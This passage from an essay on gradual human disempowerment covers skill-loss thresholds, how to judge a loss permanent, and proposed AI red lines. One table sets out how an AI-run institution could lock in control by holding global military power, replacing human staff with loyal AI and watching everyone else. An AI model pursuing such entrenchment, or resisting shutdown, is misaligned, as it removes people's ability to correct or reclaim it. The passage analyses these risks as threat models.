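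Two models from 2026 try to locate the threshold. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts a critical level of AI performance beyond which people lose a skill so thoroughly that policy alone can't restore it if the AI is later lost. According to the paper, existing evidence supports its assumptions about how fast skills decay, but not the threshold itself. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), the threshold is the point at which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would rationally choose to do it. A society that cared enough could still rebuild it. In this model, the threshold moves as AI improves and institutions delegate more.

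Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people strike, protest, form movements and change their minds, and expectations about AI can provoke upheaval before the technology arrives. A society sliding towards powerlessness without serious opposition would be unusual in history.

In viability terms, Jedlička points out that a drift in one direction doesn't show that people have no controls left. This is correct, and a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues describe how the controls themselves could disappear. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need workers, and a protest achieves little if automated police can predict and stop it. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Resistance has a good chance of working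 if it begins while governments and firms still need people, but might have none if it begins twenty years later. Since relative disempowerment could feel like prosperity, there is a real danger that resistance would begin late.

### How to tell that a loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will. A society with a 1 percent chance of recovering each year has a 37 percent chance of going a century without recovering. It would take about 300 years without recovery to rule out a yearly chance of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and about 3,000 years to rule out a chance of 0.1 percent.

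They also point out that a description of the present state can't establish irreversibility on its own. They describe the state by biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and human influence, and two societies could match on all three while only one could recover. A full enough description would separate them, as it separates C from D, but it would have to include the surviving knowledge, institutions and means of resistance that make recovery possible.

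A claim of permanence therefore needs an explanation of why each way back is closed. Finnveden and colleagues come closest to giving one. They list what has ended regimes in the past and describe how an institution run by AI systems could guard against each:

| What has ended past regimes | How an AI-run institution could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hold military and economic power over the whole world |
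| Ageing and death | Store its values digitally, with error correction and many copies |
| New technology and changing values | Consult fresh copies of the original AI, or halt progress altogether |
| Internal rebellion | Replace human staff with loyal AI systems and watch everyone else |

They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. It would need AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to build, and initial backing from most of the world's economic and military power. They acknowledge that even then it might meet a stronger alien civilisation or run out of usable resources. Still, their argument is a better reason to believe that control would be permanent than any number of years without a revolution.

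The evidence needed to call a state irreversible also depends on what the judgement is for. A low estimated chance of return is enough to forbid an agent to enter the state, because waiting for proof would mean entering it. Declaring that people already in the state are beyond help requires stronger evidence because, as with the sepsis patients, a wrong verdict could become true if people stopped trying because of it.

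### Red lines for AI

Public proposals to limit AI mostly avoid these problems by forbidding something easier to observe. More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It defines these as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. It doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, using AI for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. Some AI companies have similar limits in their own safety rules, usually tied to a model's capabilities.

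Limits of this kind are useful because an inspector can test a model before its release without forecasting the future of civilisation, and if the model fails, everyone knows which company is responsible. Some of the limits also help people recover if things go wrong. A ban on mass surveillance would deny a would-be dictatorship one of its main tools, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also suggests banning systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control of them. This "termination principle" comes closest to viability theory because it requires people to keep a particular control, but being able to stop a system protects them only if they can manage without it.

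None of the examples limits how much of a society's work or governance AI systems may take over. A country could respect them all and still replace the staff of all ten departments with AI systems.

Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the US president rejected global regulation of AI in November 2026. A few days later, the UN secretary-general asked states to develop a common framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments have made some progress on single acts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, although neither side has explained how this will work.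 The details matter because, as Shu and Wei argue about human oversight in general, a person who approves whatever a machine proposes, under time pressure and without other options, is involved only in name.

A red line could also describe a state of the world. For instance, governments could promise that people will always be able to take back any public function from AI within a year, and test this with regular drills. *The enrichment paradox* proposes something similar for skills. In its model, people keep far more of their ability when they do a fifth of all tasks without AI than when they use AI for everything. It also cites the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should fly manually more often.

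Such drills would have to be harder than current conditions require. With three human departments left, the government in the example would pass a drill that used all three, then approve the eighth replacement and lose the ability to go back. Inspectors would have to test whether two departments could do the job while three still remained.
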